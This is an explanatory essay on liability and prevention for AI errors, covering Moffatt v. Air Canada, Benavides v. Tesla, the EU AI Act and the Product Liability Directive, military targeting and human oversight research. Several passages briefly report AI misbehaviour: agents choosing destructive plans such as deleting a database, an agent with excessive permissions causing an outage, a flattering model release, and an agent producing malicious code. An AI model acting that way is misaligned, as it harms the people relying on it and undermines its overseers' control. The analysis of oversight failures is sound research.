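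Product liability is stricter on manufacturers, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended, or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. The second test is close to Hand's formula, so "liability without fault" is more like negligence than it sounds.

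Product liability applies mainly to makers and sellers. If a hospital copies a supplier's alert threshold without testing it locally, the software may not be defective, and a patient would have to sue the hospital for negligence.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU wrote its first product liability rules in 1985, when few products contained software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces them for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. (The preamble excludes only products that reached the market before that date, so the position of a product launched on the day itself is unclear.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. An older system could therefore come under the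 new rules later.

Software is now explicitly a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive leaves out open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also leaves out information, so an e-book that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is not a defective product. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose is a harder case, because the chatbot is software but its answer is arguably information.

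A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The preamble's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe just by adding warnings. Researchers have known for decades that people monitor badly, so a company whose system needs constant human monitoring will find it difficult to blame an accident entirely on a user whose attention wandered.

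The directive also deals with the problem that worried Andreas Matthias, a machine that learns to do something nobody predicted. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This closes much of the responsibility gap for compensation, but it does not show that anyone was to blame.

The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew, so it is stricter than asking what a competent team would have done. Individual countries can remove this defence for some types of product.

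Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be very hard when the evidence is inside a neural network. The directive helps them in several ways:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
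- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

These presumptions mean that a patient whose cancer went unnoticed might win without explaining how the software read the scan. The patient would still need some evidence that the software, rather than the radiologist alone, was probably at fault, and the company can try to rebut each presumption.

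The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. The patients who missed extra nursing because an algorithm used cost as a proxy for need could not have claimed for discrimination under the directive. A patient whose health suffered as a result might have had a case.

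### What a company's chatbot tells its customers

The best-known case about believing an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

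Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

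The chatbot's answer was an AI error, and the customer who took it for the airline's policy made an error about AI. But the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Courts are much less sympathetic to a lawyer who files an invented citation, because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. The law therefore treats the same false belief differently depending on whether the person had a duty to check it.

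The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal had no evidence about what kind of program the chatbot was. The tribunal's reasoning also depends on the company speaking to its own customers about its own prices, so it would be harder to apply to a general chatbot that gives a stranger wrong information about an airline.

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent some false beliefs before they do harm. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to give their customers instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This disclosure would not have helped Moffatt much, because the chatbot appeared to speak for the airline. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date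 remained 2 August 2026 when the EU postponed other parts. The duty to mark AI-generated content was postponed to 2 December 2026, according to the law firm VdA.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duty to oversee high-risk systems between the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable that person to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

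Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A radiologist with only ten seconds for each scan may have the competence and training but hardly has the support, so her hospital would probably be in breach. This is a sensible way to deal with forced errors because it puts the duty on the employer, who controls the conditions.

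The Act's wording on automation bias is weaker because it relies on awareness, which does not necessarily stop a bias. Training helped only partly in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues. For remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. But both people may well make the same mistake if they compare the same pair of lookalike photographs.

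None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an EU amendment to the Act postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new starting date for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit is 2 December 2027, and that the postponement covers all of chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26. For AI built into regulated products, VdA gives a starting date of 2 August 2028, which will usually apply to software that reads scans.

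Once the duties apply, regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). Victims do not receive that money. But if courts treat Article 14 as a mandatory safety rule under the Product Liability Directive, they could presume that a product was defective when a victim shows that the supplier ignored the article.

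### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows how a court divides fault when all three kinds of error may be present. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. It was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator and was going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

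The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Beth Bloom compared him to a captain who is responsible for a ship but trusts the first mate to step in.

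The evidence against Tesla concerned the car's design. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use the steering feature only on motorways and similar roads, but the car let them turn it on elsewhere. A Cadillac system of the time blocked use on unsuitable roads. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got round this by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. The car had already locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

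Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use such features, that no car on sale in 2019 could have stopped in those circumstances, and that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. The victims' expert conceded the last point. But under Florida law an injury can have more than one legal cause, as long as each contributed substantially, so Bloom let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

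She also let the jury decide whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately. Under Florida law, manufacturers don't have to warn people about obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that the product's name and Tesla's publicity might make that danger less obvious. Stempel (2025), reporting for Reuters, adds that the warnings in the touchscreen manual might have been hard to find. Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

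In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

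McGee was not a defendant, so he owed nothing under this verdict, but his share of the fault reduced what the victims could collect from Tesla by about $86 million. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim for a defective product does not fall because somebody else also contributed to the harm, so Tesla would have owed the full $129 million. Victims who were careless themselves can lose part of their compensation in either system. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if McGee had been the injured person, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most US states.

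Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla had argued in an earlier motion that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the injuries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard.

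The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, told the appeal court that the victims had argued the case only under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, whereas Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It also cited a 2025 Florida decision that rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case. The objection is serious, but a jury can hear evidence of gross negligence in a strict liability trial, and 23 lockouts might count as such evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court, if it upholds the award at all, to limit it to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million.

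Electrek also reports that Bloom penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. The EU's presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence is aimed at conduct like this.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves some of the responsibility away from the person in the car. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that answers for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the vehicle speeds or runs a red light while driving itself.

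Despite this protection, the user-in-charge must still be fit to drive. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they become responsible again once a set period has passed. Someone who has been reading for an hour may find it difficult to take over, for the reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983.

The Act would not have protected McGee. Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, so it could not qualify as self-driving, and British law would have treated him as an ordinary driver. The Act's best feature is probably its sharp distinction between helping a driver and replacing one, because it removes the arrangement in which software does the driving but the person takes the blame for not watching. The distinction only works if drivers know which kind of system they are using, so the Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

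Under a 2018 Act, when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims don't have to wait for a court to find a defect. As of 2025, the government planned to bring all of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

The EU AI Act does not apply to military systems, and civilians can seldom sue the maker of a missile that destroys their house. Lawyers have instead concentrated on war crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally. A soldier who fires at a bus because he mistakes it for a tank has not committed that crime, even if he was careless.

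In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Critics say that such weapons create an accountability gap, because nobody intends what the machine does by mistake. Heller answers that nobody is criminally responsible for an honest human mistake either. He thinks the gap would matter only if it were larger than the one when states use human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines don't feel fear or anger and should misidentify fewer targets.

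Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap already exists but disputes the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Armies mostly use AI to advise people, so there is often no separate machine error to count. Earlier human choices about data and targets shape the machine's suggestion, which then shapes the person's decision. She cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets, in which a source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each person. If they approved a wrong target, it would be artificial to call the error purely human or purely mechanical. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to use as a benchmark.

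Speed creates a further problem for Heller. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks and mistakenly hits civilians in 4 per cent of them, or 40. With AI, it makes 4,000 attacks and its error rate falls to 2 per cent, but the number of mistaken attacks doubles to 80, and none of them is a crime if everyone acted honestly. The figures are invented, but they show that greater accuracy alone would not make the gap smaller.

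Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. It results partly from laws written to punish intended harm and partly from governments' lack of interest in investigating unintended harm. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a commander can blame the intelligence, and an analyst can blame the commander, until everyone feels innocent. Heller is right that AI adds no new kind of gap under present law, but that doesn't justify leaving the law as it is, especially if faster targeting produces more mistakes.

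Bo expects AI to complicate all three things that a prosecutor has to prove. The first is the act, meaning that the accused launched the attack or contributed to it. It isn't clear whether an attack caused by a system's failure is the act of the commander who switched the system on. Programmers, and the officials who check whether new weapons are lawful, might also count as contributors. As people supervise weapons more and fire them less, Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, such as failing to stop an attack.

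The required mental state would also have to change. Bo expects courts to move from requiring direct intent towards asking whether the accused knew of a risk to civilians and took it anyway. This has some precedent, since judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. That standard would make it easier to prosecute a commander who approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was years old, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

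Causation is hard to establish because years may separate a programmer's decision from an attack. Courts often deal with such gaps by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. But if nobody can explain why a system selected a target, it may be impossible to say what its developer should have foreseen.

Changing only the mental state required for a conviction could make matters worse. If recklessness or failure to supervise were enough, the easiest person to convict might be the analyst who had 20 seconds to check a target, while the officers who set that pace went free. Bo warns against misplacing responsibility on operators in this way. No court has yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so her account of what would change is a forecast. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed another approach, rather like product liability, in which states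 would compensate civilians for some harms in war without proof that anyone had committed a crime.

### Does the law punish the person nearest the harm?

The cases point in different directions, depending on whether the law is punishing someone or making someone pay.

| Case or law | Person nearest the harm | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber crash in Tempe | The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment | Prosecutors declined to charge Uber |
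| Benavides v. Tesla | 67% of the fault, but not a defendant | 33% of the fault, about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The customer received compensation | The airline paid |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Generally no driving offence while the vehicle drives itself | Answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives |

In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Bo describes a similar tendency in aviation, where pilots continued to be blamed as automated systems took over more of the flying. Prosecutors have a practical reason to prefer operators as defendants. A camera had recorded the safety driver looking down, whereas Uber's decisions to remove the second employee and turn off Volvo's automatic braking probably involved many people, each of whom could give a business reason. Criminal law usually requires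 one person with a guilty state of mind, and there may be no such person when harm results from many moderately careless decisions.

Civil law more often holds the company responsible, partly because the company has the money and partly because product liability depends on the product rather than anyone's state of mind. In Benavides, the jury even tried to punish the designer, Tesla, with punitive damages. But it assigned the driver twice as much of the fault as Tesla, and the appeal court may reduce or cancel the punitive damages.

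A few cases can't show how common the pattern is, since harms that prosecutors ignore and companies settle privately leave little record. The cases also don't show that the people punished were innocent. The safety driver and McGee could each have prevented a death by looking at the road. Any unfairness arises because a prosecutor can easily prove a few seconds of inattention but will find it much harder to prove that a company spent years making that inattention likely.

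## Preventing and catching each kind of error

A court can punish a driver or make a company pay, but the same error can happen again unless somebody changes the system, what people believe about it or how they work with it. A remedy for one kind of error may not prevent another. In the Tempe crash, the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian and the safety driver's inattention needed different remedies.

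### Outside tests and staged releases

Outside testers have a good record of finding errors in AI that developers missed. Obermeyer's team discovered that a widely used algorithm treated cost as a measure of need, and researchers in Michigan found that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Both teams measured the product against a different standard from the developer's. That is probably the main advantage of outside testing, since a developer that reruns its own test will repeat any mistake in it.

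This record is one-sided because researchers have more reason to publish a failure than a pass. Outsiders also make errors, such as the wrong setting that gave OpenAI's models extra access to AISI's simulated network.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for problems before giving it to everyone. If a fault affects a share r of sessions, the chance that a trial of n sessions includes at least one faulty session is

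1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one session in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has a 63 per cent chance of including it, and a trial of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A larger trial helps only if it resembles ordinary use and somebody recognises the fault. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group, but people who enjoy flattery don't report it. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so a trial of short sessions would have missed it, however large the trial. A staged release limits the damage from faults that trials miss, because if the developer discovers one while 1 per cent of users have the new version, the other 99 per cent never encounter it.

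### A hazard analysis of a hospital alert

Testers find only what they look for, while hazard analysts start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to its possible causes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems that can hurt people even when every part works as specified. The example below applies its four steps to the imaginary hospital's alert system.

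1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is an avoidable death or injury. The hazard is a patient who deteriorates for more than half an hour without seeing a doctor.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The software pages the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor and the doctor treats the patient. The project team controls the software by setting its threshold. Each of them also needs information back, such as the patient's latest readings or a count of missed cases.
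3. **Look for unsafe actions.** For each action, the analysts consider what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or stopped too soon.
4. **Work out how each could happen,** including what each person might wrongly believe at the time, and write a requirement to prevent it.

For the action "page the ward", the last two steps might produce this:

| Unsafe action | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
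| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No page | A patient deteriorates with a score just below the threshold | The team copied the supplier's default | Run a local trial, then count missed patients every month |
| Unnecessary page | A nurse leaves a sick patient to check a healthy one | The threshold is too low | Review the threshold when false pages exceed an agreed share |
| Late page | A patient collapses at 10.05, but the next score comes at 11.00 | The software scores patients only once an hour | Calculate a new score after any abnormal reading |
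| Page stops too soon | A nurse silences the page, her shift ends and no doctor comes | The software treats a page as finished once someone has read it | Repeat the page until a doctor responds |

The first row contains an error in AI, and the last row contains a failed handover, which is an error with AI. The fourth step can also expose errors about AI, such as the doctor's belief that not being paged meant the blood results were normal. To prevent that error, the analysts might require the screen to list the data the software never receives.

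STPA depends on the analysts' imagination, and a model trained on data may behave in ways none of them imagined. Some requirements also conflict. For example, a threshold that misses fewer patients will produce more false pages. Studies comparing STPA with older methods mostly count the hazards each method finds, which doesn't show whether fewer people come to harm.

Adding safeguards has its own dangers. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complicated, tightly connected systems will eventually fail in ways their operators can't understand. At Three Mile Island, two conflicting pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe "practical drift", in which staff slowly depart from written procedures to save time while nothing seems to go wrong. A hazard analysis done before launch covers how people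 planned to work, so a hospital should repeat it once staff have settled into new habits.

### Showing doubt without creating false reassurance

A developer can prevent some errors about AI by showing how uncertain an output is. In experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. A more drastic approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 American clinicians who treated patients in written cases.

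The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with an AI that rated the likelihood of each cause. About half the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the software hid the doubtful ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was doubtful.

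| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Doubtful predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Before continuing, clinicians had to confirm that a hidden prediction was not evidence for or against the condition, but many still seem to have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only 2 points among those who had, though the second group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

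The experiment probably overstates the benefit of hiding predictions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate its own reliability instead.

Showing base rates is a gentler remedy. A sepsis alert could show that about 20 of every 100 patients with this score have sepsis, so that nobody mistakes the score for a percentage. Older research on medical tests suggests that doctors reason better with counts of patients than with percentages. The count has to come from the hospital's own records.

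### Training, warnings and the effort of checking

Training people to notice their own biases has had mixed results in medicine, even when no AI is involved. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about common errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. In another study, similar training did not reduce medical students' errors. Training about AI doesn't seem to be enough either, since the physicians in Pakistan who followed ChatGPT's altered advice had all taken a 20-hour course on AI.

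A printed warning is cheaper than a course but probably less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. It also describes a study of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them plausible falsehoods. Those who relied most on the chatbot often pasted in whole paragraphs, skipped reading the task first, and sometimes accepted a falsehood even after hesitating over it. Someone who hesitates already suspects that something is wrong, so another warning is unlikely to help much.

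The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable view of AI, or if correcting it took extra effort. This suggests why training can solve only part of the problem. Training might change an exaggerated opinion of AI, which is an error about AI, but it doesn't make a correction any quicker.

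Designers can reduce the effort of checking an AI system's answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. A legal tool that opens the cited judgment at the relevant paragraph meets that condition, but one that adds three paragraphs of reasoning about the judgment may not.

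### Limits on agents and actions that people can undo

A company can prevent many errors with AI by limiting what an agent can do. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, no matter how tired the person approving its requests is. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, favours such limits over repeated approval. He told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

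Amazon gives each agent narrow permissions and its own identity, so the log shows which employee the agent acted for. That employee remains responsible for the result. Brandwine also says that agents sometimes settle on a destructive plan, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. Telling an agent why the deletion would cause an outage reportedly worked much better than simply forbidding it. An agent could still choose to delete the database after being given the explanation, so a careful company would also withhold the permission to do so.

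Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped reviewing every action. Amazon supports its case with argument and experience, but no published measurements. The Kiro outage also supports the case, since the agent reportedly had all of an engineer's permissions. The weak point in Amazon's case is that somebody has to test the limits as well as set them, as the Hugging Face break-in shows.

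When an agent needs the power to cause damage, a company can often make the damage reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or holding outgoing messages for ten minutes. Suppose that one harmful action gets past an agent's user every ten days. If 80 per cent of such actions are reversible and staff notice three-quarters of those in time, they undo 60 per cent of the harmful actions, and lasting harm occurs once every 25 days. Staff still have to notice the harm, but they have minutes or days to do so instead of seconds. A leaked medical record or a missile strike cannot be undone, so human approval is most worthwhile for actions like these.

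### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also protect their judgment by forming it before they see the system's answer. A radiologist who writes down her reading before the software shows its own can't have copied the software's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment and makes a person think.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI offered suggestions that identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion,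 and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

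When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy more than tripled if they were forced to think, though they still did much worse than people without AI. Across all the questions, forcing people to think made almost no difference to accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

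The forcing designs reduced satisfaction less than people often suppose. On a five-point scale, participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Participants also trusted the AI less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to perform worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings may choose the riskier ones.

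The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports them as a group more than it supports answering first in particular. On the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, only participants who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it first scored 85 per cent and those who decided first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who decided first scored 8.9 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

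One likely reason is that the AI scored close to 90 per cent by itself, while the physicians scored 75 per cent without it, so deciding first mostly preserved weaker answers. The AI's second opinion may also not have been independent. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that those answers influenced an analysis the AI was supposed to make separately.

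In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to imagine changing one of its steps, others did both, and others did neither. No exercise reduced overreliance significantly more than having none. The exercise on assumptions did better than the one on changing a step, and the abstract reports that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts correctly than the group with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45).

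The review *AI Watchdog* also reports that three forcing measures did not reduce bias among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Another review, *Who Does What?* (2026), cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. Deciding first therefore seems worthwhile when the person is at least as good as the AI or when an organisation needs an independent reading, but it may lower accuracy when the AI is clearly better.

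### The dispute over the human in the loop

Many rules rely on a person who can overrule the machine at the last moment. In *Designing Lethal Decisions* (2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, management professor Michael Santoro argues that this safeguard is least reliable in war, where people most want it.

He imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They judge it by its movements, its timing and any unusual behaviour. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model; otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. A hurried person will probably also misjudge a situation that is too new for a model trained on extensive data.

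A trade-off remains between missing real threats and killing civilians, similar to the one in setting a hospital's alert threshold. Santoro wants military and political leaders to settle it when they design the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of its attacks, instead of second-guessing single decisions.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits his argument well, because they had almost no information that the machine lacked. But a soldier who sees children climbing out of the van may have information that the model lacks. Engineers could add that cue to the model, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

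Systemic failure is also hard to detect. Suppose that a system's rate of mistaken strikes rises from 2 to 6 per cent, and that an operator will stop it at the third mistake. Over fifty strikes at the higher rate, there is about a 42 per cent chance that she will see fewer than three mistakes and let all fifty strikes go ahead. This assumes that she learns of every mistake immediately, but in war it can take months to establish what a missile hit.

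*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives a different reason to distrust overrides. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could provide the oversight that any of these policies required. London police judged face matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended release, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

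Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that never does is useless. Such rules also shift blame down to the people who use the tools. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the face recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

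Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win public approval. He does not want to leave decisions to machines alone, and he thinks oversight may improve somewhat with measures such as having people make their own decision before seeing the algorithm's output.

Defenders of keeping a human in the loop argue that people catch errors the designers never foresaw. The programmer who refused malicious code from AISI's agent did so without any safeguard AISI had planned. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, as Green himself acknowledges. The scientist in the X-ray experiments caught some errors just by noticing that a chart looked wrong. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues support the defenders only for tasks at which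 people were better than the AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) also shows that professionals don't automatically approve what an AI system reports. In their first year of using software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported, but agreed with 97 per cent of its all-clears. The rejection rate later fell, which could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped questioning it. The study has not yet established whether their decisions helped patients.

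Defenders also argue that somebody must answer for the decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a clinician should make the decision and be accountable for it, and that designers must keep the clinician actively involved because merely having a person in the process isn't enough. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that commanders may use scores and procedures as "moral insulation" from the violence they order. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions and argues that this would preserve military effectiveness.

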